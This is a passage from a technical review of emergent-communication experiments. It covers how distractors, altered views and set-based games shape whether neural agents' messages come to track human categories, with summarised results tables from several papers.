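| 100% | 50% | 90% | 90% |

If the sender names only one attribute, shape becomes a better choice than colour once the program forces a colour match in about 9% of rounds. When it forces one in every round, a sender that already names the shape gains nothing by adding the colour, so the agents have no reason to develop colour words.

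These figures show how well a code can score, but they don't predict which code the agents will learn. In the pixel games, agents named colour even when naming shape would have scored just as well, probably because colour is easier to extract from an image.

### Agents ignore a feature that rarely helps

Dessí, Crepaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Focus on What's Informative and Ignore What's not*, tested how agents respond when one feature becomes less useful. Each object was a list of five features with four possible values each. The sender described the target with a single symbol from a vocabulary of 1,100, and the receiver had to tell the target from one distractor. In one condition, all values were equally common. In the other, 75% of objects had the same value for the first feature, and the other three values appeared in 15%, 5% and 5% of objects.

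When a feature's values are equally common, two random objects differ in it 75% of the time. With the skewed values, they differ in the first feature only 41% of the time, so naming that feature alone would win 70.5% of rounds instead of 87.5%. The researchers ran about 1,000 pairs of agents in each condition and measured how many bits of information the symbols carried about each feature. The maximum was 1.15 bits for the skewed feature and 2 bits otherwise.

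| Values of feature 1 | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 | Accuracy | Messages used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally common | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 98.6% | 50 |
| Skewed | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 98.5% | 46 |

The agents almost completely ignored the skewed feature, even though it still distinguished four in ten pairs. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the networks and the reward were the same in both conditions and the results are averaged over many runs.

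The researchers were surprised that the agents also made better use of the other four features. Much of this increase comes from spreading the same amount of information over fewer features. In any one run, the symbols mainly reflected three features, which could be any three of the five when all were equally useful. When one was no longer useful, the three came from the remaining four. That alone would raise the average for each of the four from 0.61 to about 0.74 bits, and the measured average was about 0.82.

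The table also shows that the symbols were not simply names for feature values. In the first condition, the messages had an entropy of 5.46 bits, but the information they carried about each of the five features adds up to only about 3 bits. If the sender always used the same symbol for the same object, the remaining information must concern combinations of features. For example, a symbol might cover red squares and blue circles without standing for any colour or shape. Distractors can therefore make a feature worth signalling even if each of its values doesn't get its own symbol.

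### Distractors that belong together in real life

In the real world, some objects appear together more often than others. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore tried a variant of their 2018 game with attribute lists, in which the program drew distractors according to how often objects appear together in photo captions. This made a goat more likely to appear with a sheep and a cow than with a bike and an eggplant.

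Soon after training began, the agents succeeded as much as 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among five candidates, but they then took longer to learn than they did with random distractors. Lazaridou and colleagues think the agents first learned to guess among the candidates that fitted the topic, which gave them an easy early gain that was hard to improve on. The game was also harder because things that occur together tend to share attributes.

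Distractors that depend on the target can even reveal it without any message. Suppose a goat target always comes with a sheep as its distractor, a sheep with a dog, and a dog with a goat. A receiver that sees a goat and a sheep can conclude that the goat is the target, because a sheep target would have come with a dog. Real co-occurrence statistics are much less regular, but they can provide similar clues. In such games, a success rate above $1/K$ with $K$ candidates doesn't prove that the receiver uses the message, so an experimenter should check how well the receiver does when the messages are scrambled.

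The new distractors also changed which objects shared a message. The researchers calculated the median similarity between the attribute lists of objects with the same message.

| Maximum message length | Random distractors | Co-occurring distractors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 symbols | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| 5 symbols | 0.43 | 0.17 |

With random distractors, a goat and a sheep rarely appear together, so the agents can use the same message for both and make few errors. When the two often appear together, the agents have to distinguish them, and they make fewer errors if the goat shares a message with something it never appears with.

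A score based on category labels would count this as a loss of meaning, but human languages have the same kind of ambiguity. English speakers use "bat" for an animal and for sports equipment, and context usually makes clear which they mean. A low purity score may therefore reflect either efficient use of context or a lack of concepts. Still, someone learning the agents' word for "goat" from examples would have a harder time if the word also referred to unrelated objects.

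### Four levels of similarity, and a translation into English

If similar distractors force agents to make finer distinctions, harder games might produce richer messages that are closer to human language. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, started from roughly this hypothesis. They trained agents on photographs from COCO, a dataset with 80 labelled object categories grouped into 12 supercategories, such as animals. The sender saw only the target and sent six symbols from a vocabulary of 64, and the receiver chose among ten pictures.

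There were four versions of the game. For a target showing a giraffe, the nine distractors would be:

- *Random*: any pictures from the collection.
- *Inter-category*: one picture from each of nine categories other than giraffes.
- *Supercategory*: pictures that also contain an animal.
- *Category*: pictures that also contain a giraffe.

The researchers then tried to translate the messages into English without a single example of a message paired with its meaning. Their program had only a collection of messages and a separate collection of English captions. It learned in three stages:

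1. A language model trains on English text.
2. It continues training on the agents' messages, so that it represents the symbols and English words in a shared space.
3. It translates messages into English and back again, and English into messages and back again, and learns to recover the original each time. It also practises repairing sentences with missing or shuffled words.

This can work if the two collections have a similar structure. For instance, if the agents have a group of messages for skateboarding scenes, those messages may relate to their other messages much as captions about skateboarding relate to other captions.

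Levy and colleagues scored each translation by comparing it with five human captions of the same picture and keeping the best match. One of their measures, BLEU, rates the overlap in words and short phrases on a scale from 0 to 100. Another, the CLIP score, uses a separate network to estimate how well the English translation fits the picture.

| | Random | Inter-category | Supercategory | Category |
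|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with ten candidates | 80.2% | 78.4% | 77.4% | 70.5% |
| Share of the 64 symbols used | 68% | 66% | 73% | 56% |
| Message entropy | 7.8 | 7.7 | 9.3 | 6.8 |
| BLEU | 6.85 | 9.21 | 6.08 | 7.41 |
| CLIP score | 0.183 | 0.191 | 0.176 | 0.180 |

The Inter-category game produced the most translatable messages, and the Supercategory game produced the least translatable. The hardest game, Category, came second on BLEU. Making the distractors more similar therefore did not bring the messages steadily closer to English.

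#### Why the Inter-category messages translated best

Levy and colleagues suspect that the agents in the Inter-category game relied more on object categories, which fits the mechanism above. The program took the distractors from other categories, so the target's category would separate it from most of them, and people who write captions name objects too. Random distractors also tend to differ from the target in category, but they follow the make-up of the collection, so common categories appear often. In the Inter-category game, a rare category was as likely to supply a distractor as a common one.

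Another analysis covered Inter-category messages for pictures that contained only one labelled kind of object. For 67% of the messages, more than half of the pictures belonged to a single supercategory, and for 23%, more than nine-tenths did. The messages were clearly related to categories. But this analysis covered only one of the four games, so it doesn't show that messages in the other three were less conceptual.

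The advantage in translation is also modest, at 2.4 BLEU points over the Random game. That is about four times the combined standard error, but the researchers translated only three protocols per game. The difference in CLIP scores is well within the margin of error. Human captions scored 0.29 on that measure and translations of untrained agents' messages scored 0.15, and the best game covered less than a third of that gap.

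In the published examples, the program seems to recover the general scene and fill in details that are common in captions. A woman with a tennis racket became a man with a tennis racket, a man in a black shirt holding a phone became a person in a blue shirt holding a phone, and another translation added a computer mouse that wasn't in the picture. These examples come from the 1,000 best-scoring translations, so typical ones will be worse.

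Translations from Chinese by the same method scored only 5.65 on BLEU. Levy and colleagues suggest this may be because the Chinese collection had only about 30,000 captions, so the low score doesn't show that the agents' codes are closer to English than Chinese is. Messages from untrained agents scored 0.07, which shows that training mattered. A tougher baseline would compare each translation with captions of a different picture, since any fluent caption will share some words with them.

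#### Why harder games need not give more human messages

When the target and every distractor contain a giraffe, a message meaning "giraffe" doesn't help the receiver find the target, so the agents have to use other differences between the images. Levy and colleagues suggest that these may be low-level features such as camera angle, background or object size. People can see these differences too, but they seldom mention them in captions. Making the distractors more similar to the target can therefore remove the reward for communicating the distinctions that have common names.

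The researchers based this explanation on the small number of symbols the Category agents used, and did not test it directly. The number of symbols is weak evidence, because even 36 symbols (56% of the vocabulary) would allow more than two billion different six-symbol messages. The low entropy is more informative, because it shows that the agents relied on relatively few messages in the game that seems to require the finest distinctions. But they might also have done so because training got stuck on a poor code.

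The Category game may not have ruled out object names as completely as its description suggests, either. COCO photographs often contain several labelled objects. If the program categorizes a picture of a tennis match as "person", the distractors may show people eating or surfing, and a message about tennis will still identify the target. This could help explain why the translations of the Category messages scored fairly well.

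Another explanation from Levy and colleagues is that simple, predictable messages are easier to translate. When they tested translation from English into messages, the Category game scored 39.3 on BLEU and the Supercategory game 14.6. But repetitive messages make it easier to score well. In one Category example, five of the six symbols are the same, so a program that has learned to repeat that symbol will get most of the message right.

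Translatability thus depends on both what the messages are about and how regular they are. The Supercategory agents had the most varied messages, and some of that variety might reflect things people would recognize. A low BLEU score cannot show whether messages describe such things in varied ways or describe nothing a person would notice.

### When only a relation can identify the target

A designer can also influence the messages by hiding the target's features from the sender. *Speaking Your Language* (Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues, 2024) did this in a game with numbers instead of pictures. The receiver saw a long sequence of different numbers between 0 and 59 in random order. The sender saw only five neighbouring numbers from it, with the target blanked out, such as 12, 10, blank, 3, 15. The receiver had to pick the target from five candidates. Since the sender couldn't see the missing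 number, it could only describe the target's position, for example "just after 10".

All 16 pairs of agents reached more than 98% accuracy with messages of three symbols from a vocabulary of 26. To find out what the messages meant, the researchers looked for pieces of a message $x$ that occurred unusually often with a particular number or position $y$. They used normalized pointwise mutual information:

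$$\text{NPMI}(x,y)=\frac{\log\dfrac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}}{-\log p(x,y)}.$$

It is 1 if the two always occur together, 0 if they are independent and −1 if they never do.

More than 90% of the pairs had special messages for targets at or next to either end of the sequence. A quarter developed two-part messages that gave a number and its position relative to the target. In one pair, "0, 2" meant the number 18 and "7" meant that the target was two places away on a particular side.

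Lipinski and colleagues checked these meanings by composing messages themselves and sending them to the receiver. Their messages for the ends of the sequence worked 90% of the time. Two-part messages worked only 30% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing, although one pair of agents reached 78%. The dictionary therefore covers the special cases well but leaves out most of what a typical pair communicates.

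The distractors made this game easier than it looks because they were random numbers rather than the target's neighbours. Suppose the sequence contains all 60 numbers and the sender only names a number within two places of the target. The receiver can rule out every candidate more than two places from the named number. Three other numbers are also within that range, but they seldom appear among the four distractors, so this strategy would win about 90% of rounds. The agents did better, so they must have conveyed more, but they could have done so by naming two neighbours, without expressing "left" or "right". The order would matter much more if the distractors came from the target's immediate surroundings.

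### When the sender sees the context

In the games above, the sender has to prepare for distractors it cannot see. A sender that sees the distractors can name just the feature that sets the target apart in the current round. With eight colours and five shapes, it could describe a red box as "box" when the other object is a red sphere and as "red" when the other object is a blue box. One word for each colour and shape, 13 in total, would win 98.75% of rounds against a random distractor, losing only half of the rounds where the two objects are identical. A sender that sees only the target would need 40 different messages, one for each combination of colour and shape, to do as well.

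In this code, "red" always applies to red things, and only the choice between "red" and "box" depends on the context. But agents that see the distractors can also develop purely relative codes, so they can use the context efficiently without any concepts.

#### General and specific names

People often solve this problem by choosing a more general or more specific name. *Context Shapes Emergent Communication about Concepts at Different Levels of Abstraction* (Kobrock, Ohmer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with fruit. "Melon" may be enough in a coarse context, where the alternatives are very different, but a fine context, where they are similar, may call for "watermelon". Someone comparing varieties of watermelon would need a still more specific name, such as "Carolina Cross".

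Ohmer and other collaborators had studied such hierarchies in 2022. In their game, a concept could be as general as "circle" or as specific as "red dotted circle", and the context determined how specific the agents had to be. The agents learned to do this and could also communicate new concepts. To express a general concept, they sometimes left out the attributes that didn't matter and sometimes signalled explicitly that an attribute was irrelevant. English speakers can do either, by asking for "a circle" or for "a circle of any colour".

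Kobrock and colleagues separated how specific a concept is from how closely the distractors resemble the target. Even a specific concept can come with an easy context. If the target is a red dotted circle and the distractors are blue striped squares, "red" is enough. If the distractors are red dotted squares, only "circle" helps. When the researchers compared senders that could see the distractors with senders that couldn't, only the first group learned to adapt its messages to the context. In a follow-up, *Agents generalize to novel levels of abstraction by using adaptive linguistic strategies*, Kobrock, Ohmer and colleagues (2025) found that agents can also handle levels of abstraction they did not meet in training.

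These games use symbolic input, so they show that agents can learn which attributes to mention, but not that the agents would find those attributes in a photograph.

#### A context-dependent code that a population shares

Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, studied senders that see the whole scene in larger populations and with real photographs. Ten agents took turns as sender and receiver, with a new pairing for each round. The sender had 100 symbols and chose one by comparing how well each would fit the target $t$ and the other pictures $e_j$:

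$$\delta(t,w)=\operatorname{sim}(t,w)-\max_{j\neq t}\operatorname{sim}(e_j,w).$$

Here $\operatorname{sim}$ is the learned similarity between a picture and a symbol $w$. A high score means that the symbol suits the target much better than it suits any distractor. The actual system uses a smoother version of the maximum, so that every distractor affects learning. If all ten faces in a scene are smiling, a symbol for smiling faces gets a low score even though it describes the target.

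With ten candidates, the agents won 97.4% of rounds on celebrity faces and 96.5% on everyday scenes. When the researchers removed the comparison and let the sender choose the symbol that best fitted the target alone, success fell to 38.1% on faces and 9.7% on scenes, and the result on scenes was no better than guessing. Agents could in principle win about 96% of such rounds by naming the target alone, if they used 100 symbols equally often. These agents probably failed to learn a good code without the comparison, which also gives them a richer training signal.

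The ceiling formula gives separate evidence that the successful agents' messages depended on the context. On the everyday scenes, about 33 symbols accounted for 95% of their messages. Allowing for the rarer symbols, a sender that ignored the distractors could have won at most about 88% of rounds with this vocabulary. The agents won 96.5%, so they must sometimes have used different symbols for the same picture in different scenes.

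Two agents that saw the same scene with the same target still chose the same symbol about 82% of the time, for faces as well as everyday scenes. The experiment encouraged this agreement by training receivers to imitate the sender's choice of symbol and by having every agent play both roles. When half of the agents only sent and half only received, agreement on the everyday scenes dropped to 10%, because each receiver learned each sender's separate code.

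The symbols for faces matched groups of attributes that tend to occur together. Symbol 71 was associated with smiling, young and blond people, and symbol 93 with older, grey-haired men. Someone could learn to recognize either group from examples. But the sender chooses a symbol by comparing faces, so symbol 71 might refer to a serious, dark-haired young man when the other nine people are elderly. The researchers' table of attributes would miss such cases because it shows the average use of each symbol.

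### What people do with fine and coarse contexts

According to *Superordinate referring expressions in abstraction*, human speakers also adapt to context, but they tend to prefer "basic-level" words such as "dog" to more general ones such as "animal". The agents in these games have no such preference unless their input or training provides it.

In *From partners to populations*, Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021) tested how context affects new words by having pairs of people communicate with invented labels such as "niwa". The objects formed a hierarchy, with shape at the top, then colour or texture, then finer differences such as light and dark blue. In the fine condition, there was always a distractor that differed from the target only at the finest level. In the coarse condition there never was, so a word for "blue square" was specific enough. A mixed condition alternated randomly between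 the two.

Hawkins and colleagues also simulated the game with a model in which a speaker and listener infer from each round what their partner means by a label. The model predicts that people will settle on the most general words that still work. In simulations with four squares and eight labels, the number of different words stayed about the same in the fine condition and fell in the coarse one, where agents also learned faster. The human participants showed the same pattern.

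So people also develop words for the distinctions that their context requires. But a limitation of the simulation points to a difference between people and neural networks. The simulation showed only two squares at a time, so in the fine condition two labels, one for the lighter square and one for the darker, would have been enough for all four. The model could not reach this solution because its designers gave it a fixed list of possible meanings, such as "square", "blue square" and "light blue square". A neural network has no such list, so in the same context it may well use the two comparative labels, where the model needs four names.

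### Is a code tuned to its distractors only a temporary convention?

*Emergent Communication of Generalizations* argues that games about a single object in a shared visual context are "prone to overfitting" and don't encourage language that is useful for anything else. This could happen in the example with eight colours, where agents that always see distractors of the target's colour may learn to name shapes perfectly but will do no better than chance when the shapes match and the colours differ. On this view, they have learned something that works only in one game, and calling their symbol for boxes a concept overstates what they learned.

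Levy and colleagues' results add to this concern. Even when agents trained on the same type of game, how well a picture's message translated in one run was practically uncorrelated with how well it translated in another. The distractors evidently influence the code, but its details depend on chance differences between training runs.

People often make temporary conventions too. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a speaker who repeatedly describes an abstract figure to the same partner first calls it "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" but shortens this to "martini" after a few rounds. People who overhear the short version often can't understand it. Which words last also depends on the context, since "skater" is more likely to last than "leg" if several of the figures have a visible leg.

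Some of these conventions spread. In another experiment, Hawkins and colleagues divided 92 people into groups of four, and each person played with the other three in turn. Descriptions got longer again whenever someone met a new partner, but first descriptions were shorter with each new partner. People who were not currently playing together also came to use more of the same words. A temporary agreement can become shared vocabulary when the same distinction stays useful with different partners. The researchers point out that we rarely name individual trees in a garden, while a famous giant sequoia is called General Sherman.

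Dependence on context doesn't disqualify a code, since many human expressions depend on context too. But that doesn't make the agents' symbols like ordinary words. A person who has been saying "the box" can switch to "the red one" when all the candidates are boxes, and "box" will still mean the same thing afterwards. An agent trained only with distractors of the same colour as the target has no colour word to switch to. If the sender also saw both the target and the distractor, even its symbol for boxes might mean something like "the one with more corners".

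An experiment could separate these cases by training agents with one kind of distractor and testing the same messages with another. Levy and colleagues' four games would suit this. For instance, the receiver from the Inter-category game could be given that game's messages with Category distractors. Its success should fall, because a word for "giraffe" cannot pick out one giraffe among ten. But if the receiver spreads its choices over the giraffes and rejects an added zebra, the message still means "giraffe". If it starts choosing zebras or empty fields, the message's meaning depended on the old distractors.

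## Giving sender and receiver different views of the target

Distractors determine which differences are worth signalling. A designer can also give the sender and receiver different views of the target, which limits the properties they can use to identify it.

If the sender and receiver get the same image file, they share everything in it, down to the value of the pixel in the upper left corner. If the receiver gets a cropped and recoloured copy instead, it can infer almost nothing about the sender's image from that pixel. The agents can only coordinate on information present in both views. They don't need what philosophers call common knowledge, where each also knows that the other knows, and so on.

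Let $X_S$ be what the sender sees, $X_R$ the receiver's view of the target, and $M$ the message. The sender computes $M$ from $X_S$ alone, so a standard result in information theory, the data processing inequality, gives

$$I(M;X_R)\le I(X_S;X_R).$$

The message can carry no more information about the receiver's view than the two views share. If a property of the sender's picture is independent of everything in the receiver's, naming it doesn't help the receiver identify the target.

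Most changes to a picture weaken the link between the views without cutting it. Suppose a property has $m$ equally common values, and the receiver's copy of the target keeps the sender's value with probability $r$ and otherwise has one of the other values at random. There is one distractor. The receiver picks the candidate that has the named value, and guesses if both or neither have it. An original calculation gives its accuracy as

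$$A=\frac12+\frac12\left(r-\frac1m\right).$$

Here are three codes with invented values of $m$ and $r$:

| Property named | Values ($m$) | Accuracy with identical pictures | Chance that the value survives ($r$) | Accuracy with altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact brightness | 100 | 99.5% | 5% | 52% |
| Dark or bright | 2 | 75% | 80% | 65% |
| Object category | 10 | 95% | 100% | 95% |

When sender and receiver see identical pictures, exact brightness identifies the target more reliably than object category. When their copies are altered, category works better, but the crude brightness code still does better than guessing. Different views therefore favour properties that the alterations preserve, whether or not people have names for them.

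### Cropped and recoloured copies

The mildest method, data augmentation, alters one photograph separately for each agent. Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni took the idea from SimCLR, a method for training vision networks without labels. SimCLR makes two altered copies of every photograph and trains a network to produce similar lists of numbers for copies of the same photograph and different lists for copies of different photographs. This is close to a reference game, except that the network's "message" is a list of numbers instead of a symbol.

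Dessì and colleagues trained their agents on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a labelled collection. The vision networks started with random weights, so they had no human labels to draw on. The sender saw only the target and chose one of 2,048 symbols, and the receiver chose among 128 candidates. In half of the versions, the program randomly cropped, recoloured and blurred each picture separately for each agent. The researchers also varied whether the agents shared a vision network.

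They tested all four versions on unaltered photographs of the 1,000 training categories and of 80 new categories, such as eucalyptus, yellowtail and drawer. They also ran the noise test with images of random pixels. Chance is 0.8% in all of these tests.

| Training pictures | Vision networks | Known categories | New categories | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Separate | 91.2% | 90.8% | 43.4% |
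| Identical | Shared | 92.8% | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Altered copies | Separate | 81.5% | 72.0% | 0.8% |
| Altered copies | Shared | 82.2% | 73.7% | 0.8% |

Agents trained on identical pictures could communicate about images of random pixels, but agents trained on altered copies could not. Success on these noise images was much more likely when the agents shared a vision network. Two copies of the same network compute the same numbers from the same picture, so both agents have access to every feature, however arbitrary. Separate networks have to learn to extract the same feature, which already limits what the agents have in common.

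Without augmentation, accuracy hardly changed on new categories of object, as we would expect if the agents' code had little to do with objects. With augmentation and separate networks, accuracy fell by 9.5 points, so this code seems more closely tied to the categories in the training photographs.

A second test in the paper is more convincing than the noise test because it uses real photographs. The researchers also altered the two agents' copies during testing. With separate vision networks, the scores of agents trained on identical pictures fell from 91.2% to 1.9%, though the photographs still showed much the same objects. Agents trained on altered copies still scored 65.6%. The agents trained on identical pictures must have depended on details that cropping, recolouring or blurring destroys.

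#### How closely the symbols match categories

Dessì and colleagues then compared the symbols with ImageNet's labels. As a demanding benchmark, they trained SimCLR on the same photographs, clustered its output into 2,048 groups, and treated each group as a symbol.

| Source of the symbols | Mutual information, known | WordNet similarity, known | Mutual information, new | WordNet similarity, new |
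|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical pictures, separate networks | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Identical pictures, shared network | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Altered copies, separate networks | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Altered copies, shared network | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Clustered SimCLR features | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.30 |

The agents did about as well as the clustering program, which is impressive because the program is designed to form coherent groups, while the agents only had to find pictures.

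But a mutual information of 0.58 overstates how well the symbols match the categories, because shuffled symbols would also score high. The test set had about 50 photographs from each of 1,000 categories, spread over some 2,000 symbols. A typical symbol therefore covered about 24 photographs, and even a random set of 24 rules out most of the 1,000 labels. By this report's own estimate, based on the paper's account of how unevenly the agents used their symbols, shuffled symbols would score about 0.49. The adjusted score, on which chance is zero, would then be around 0.15. WordNet similarity is better evidence here because it more than doubled with augmentation, from 0.08 to 0.18.

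The symbols also follow distinctions that ImageNet's labels don't make, such as "birds on branches" and "dogs indoors". One symbol seemed to cover living things in the grass and another only mammals in the grass. Such groups fit the principle, because a random crop of a bird on a branch usually keeps part of each. Both can then help the receiver, and the reward doesn't separate the object from its surroundings. Such symbols also transfer well. None of the new categories appeared in training, but their photographs still showed birds in trees and things that glow in the dark, and the sender used the same symbols for them.

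Augmentation also changed what the vision networks learned. A simple classifier trained on the sender's visual features named the right ImageNet category for 59–60% of photographs when the game had used augmentation, but for less than 5% when sender and receiver had seen identical pictures. The same test gave 60.6% for SimCLR's features and 76.5% for features from a network trained on labels. Consistent with the other results, senders trained on identical pictures had learned to identify photographs but had barely learned to recognize what was in them.

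### Hashes that survive the alterations

An agent that can't use exact pixels might still use a robust hash, a fingerprint that stays the same when the picture changes slightly. Mihai and Hare considered this possibility when they tested whether noise and rotation would make messages more meaningful. Each of their 2019 results came from a single trained model. In their 2021 follow-up, *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, they averaged seven runs and also altered the images independently for each agent.

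The sender sent messages of up to five symbols about small photographs from ten categories, and the receiver ranked 128 candidates. As before, the researchers counted how many of the receiver's top five belonged to the target's category. The count runs from about 1.4 for a pure hash to 5 for a message that fully conveys the category. They compared three vision networks: one that had learned from ImageNet's labels, one with fixed random weights, and one that learned during the game.

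| Pictures | Vision network | Accuracy | Target's category in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for both agents | Trained on labels | 90% | 1.86 |
| Same for both agents | Random | 93% | 1.69 |
| Same for both agents | Learned in the game | 94% | 1.50 |
| Sender's rotated | Trained on labels | 80% | 2.03 |
| Sender's rotated | Random | 80% | 1.70 |
| Sender's rotated | Learned in the game | 92% | 1.59 |
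| Both altered independently | Trained on labels | 48% | 2.14 |
| Both altered independently | Random | 42% | 1.68 |
| Both altered independently | Learned in the game | 72% | 2.00 |

When the sender and receiver saw identical pictures, the network that learned in the game was the most accurate, but it learned something close to a hash, and its messages revealed the least about categories. Even the random network's messages revealed more, presumably because pictures of similar things have similar colours and textures, and the random network's output preserves some of that similarity.

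Adding random noise to the sender's picture had almost no effect. The noise differs from pixel to pixel and largely cancels out over a patch, so a code based on the patch's average colour would still work. Rotating the sender's picture by quarter turns helped slightly, but it doesn't change the picture's overall colours. The researchers also point out that when only the sender's picture changes, the sender might learn to undo the change. Altering both pictures independently prevents this.

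Independent cropping and recolouring had a much larger effect on the network that learned in the game, raising the count from 1.50 to 2.00. That moved its messages from about 3% to 17% of the way between a pure hash and a full description of the category. Measured by the average rank of all candidates from the target's category, they moved from about 6% to 34% of the way. Most of what identified the target was still something other than its category. Mihai and Hare say this could be a meaningful attribute of the object or just a sturdier hash, and they can't easily tell which.

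They also had the sender predict how far its picture had been rotated. Recognizing the object should help with this, because you have to know what a horse looks like to tell that it is upside down. With noise and rotation applied to the sender's pictures, the extra task raised the category count from 1.58 to 2.05 and lowered accuracy from 90% to 72%. Combining it with independent alterations raised the count to 2.22, but accuracy fell to 53%.

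Messages can become more meaningful without a loss of accuracy, however. Pretraining the vision network with SimCLR raised the accuracy of agents with the rotation task from 72% to 84% and their count from 2.05 to 2.19.

### Moving the object

The next method changes the scene itself. As we saw, hiding position from the receiver led agents to name colours in Lazaridou and colleagues' pixel games. Rodríguez Luna, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) tested the idea more systematically in *Internal and external pressures on language emergence*. They took the idea from object constancy, the ability to recognize an object as the same when it moves or the light changes.

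Each picture showed one of three shapes, in one of three colours and one of two sizes, somewhere on a three-by-three grid. The receiver chose among four pictures. In one version, its target had the same shape, colour and size as the sender's but a different position. In another, the two targets differed only in brightness. The researchers did three runs of each version and, after training, tried to predict each property from the messages.

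| | Chance | Identical pictures | Different brightness | Different position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game accuracy | 25% | 99% | 99% | 91% |
| Shape predicted | 33% | 56% | 54% | 84% |
| Colour predicted | 33% | 84% | 82% | 100% |
| Size predicted | 50% | 86% | 81% | 100% |
| Row predicted | 33% | 98% | 100% | 33% |
| Column predicted | 33% | 98% | 100% | 33% |

When the object's position changed between the two views, the messages no longer encoded position at all and instead described shape, colour and size. Changing the brightness had almost no effect, because the agents could still use position to identify the target. Changing a property between views only blocks codes that depend on that property, so the designer has to anticipate which shortcut the agents will take.

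The ceiling formula explains the results well. With four candidates and identical pictures, agents can win 97% of rounds by naming position, colour and size, and 99% by also naming shape. When position is useless, they can win only 78% by naming colour and size, and 92% by adding shape. Naming shape therefore adds 14 percentage points instead of 2, although the shapes are no easier to recognize. The formula also explains why accuracy dropped to 91%, which is within a point of what perfect descriptions of shape, colour and size could achieve.

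However, these agents did not reuse their descriptions well. Rodríguez Luna and colleagues retrained them without red triangles, blue squares and green circles, then tested them with those objects as targets. Agents whose objects moved won only 33% of rounds, compared with 25% for guessing. Those with identical pictures won 60%, but they could locate an unfamiliar object by its position without describing it. Messages can therefore match human categories reliably within the training set without having separate, reusable parts for "red" and "triangle".

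Different views also do not guarantee that messages name the objects in a scene. Keresztury and Bruni (2020), in *Compositional Properties of Emergent Languages in Deep Learning*, used pictures of several letters. The receiver's target kept the spatial relations among the letters in the sender's picture but differed in other ways, while each of the two distractors changed at least one relation. The agents won about 90% of rounds, yet the researchers could not identify the letters from the messages. They concluded that the agents communicated about lower-level properties.

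This conclusion may go too far. If all three candidates contained the same letters, as seems likely from the design, a list of letters would not have distinguished them. The agents would have needed to convey the arrangement, and might have done this by describing where the dark strokes were dense or sparse. Such a code could still work after the changes to the picture, even if the agents had no concept of a letter, but the experiment didn't show which property they used.

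### Another member of the same category

In the different-image game of 2017, the receiver sees a different photograph of the same kind of object. This removes far more shared detail, such as background, pose and lighting. But in the 2018 replication, most sender-receiver pairs failed to learn the game, and the best pair also succeeded on images of noise.

Kubricht, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Grounded Language Acquisition From Object and Action Imagery*, found a much stronger association between messages and categories. They used sketches of 20 kinds of object, and drawings that traced how people's joints moved during 20 kinds of action. In a standard reference game, the receiver had to find the sender's picture among 32. In the other version, called contrastive learning, they trained the receiver to match the message to a different picture from the same category and to reject pictures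 from other categories. They then trained a separate program to predict the category from the ten-symbol messages.

| Pictures | Same-picture game | Matching within a category | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 33% | 88% | 5% |
| Actions | 55% | 87% | 5% |

The gain was large for nearly every object. For example, accuracy rose from 18% to 93% for butterflies and from 21% to 87% for horses. Only fish, at 55%, remained hard to identify.

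However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of different pictures. The second version had a vision network that learned during training, while the first used fixed features from a network trained on photographs. The second version also had a vocabulary of 32 symbols, compared with 1,024 in the first, although the first sender used only about 30 of them. Most importantly, the second version used category labels to choose both the matching picture and the distractors. Naming the category would always lead to the right answer, so the agents were in effect learning to classify. Kubricht and colleagues attribute the improvement to this extra supervision.

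The messages were also less word-like than one would expect from the scores. A whole message reliably identified a category, but its individual symbols had no constant meaning. For one seagull, the sender used symbol 4 once and then symbol 24 nine times. The researchers traced which parts of the picture affected each symbol and found that the first 24s depended on the seagull's legs, later ones on its body and then its head. In a drawing of jumping jacks, symbol 1 corresponded to the torso, but it didn't have that meaning for other actions.

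### Describing a whole set

A pair of photographs can still share something incidental, such as a green background. Mu and Goodman's solution in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations* was to have the sender describe many examples at once, since an incidental feature is unlikely to be present in all of them. They compared three games:

- In the *reference game*, both agents see the same single target, repeated several times, among the same distractors.
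- In the *set-reference game*, both see the same set of different targets that belong to one concept, such as several red triangles.
- In the *concept game*, each agent sees its own examples of the concept and its own distractors.

The sender's input marks which pictures are targets but doesn't name the concept. The receiver classifies each of its pictures separately as target or distractor, so guessing is right half the time. One dataset had coloured shapes, with ten targets and ten distractors per round and concepts as complicated as "blue or rectangle". The other had bird photographs, with five targets from one species and five distractors.

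| Dataset | Game | Accuracy, familiar concepts | Accuracy, new concepts | Adjusted mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Reference | 97% | 98% | 0.04 |
| Shapes | Set-reference | 92% | 87% | 0.59 |
| Shapes | Concept | 88% | 75% | 0.66 |
| Birds | Reference | 93% | 89% | 0.05 |
| Birds | Set-reference | 89% | 78% | 0.17 |
| Birds | Concept | 88% | 73% | 0.26 |

Messages became much more strongly associated with concepts, especially shapes. Agents in the concept game usually described red triangles as "deeee", while agents in the reference game used a wide variety of messages for different pictures of red triangles.

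The reference game used different labels, so the last column is not entirely a like-for-like comparison. For birds, the "concept" in that game was one individual's list of attributes, while in the other games it was the species. The researchers also tested every pair of agents on every game, which removes this problem. The difference remains, as agents trained on single targets scored 0.02 for shapes and 0.03 for birds on the concept game.

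In the concept game, where agents must describe a set to a partner who sees different examples, agents trained on single shapes did no better than guessing, and agents trained on single birds scored only 56%. Agents trained on the set-reference game scored 90% for shapes and 75% for birds, although they had always seen the same pictures as their partners in training. Agents trained on the concept game could also describe single targets, with 82–83% accuracy.

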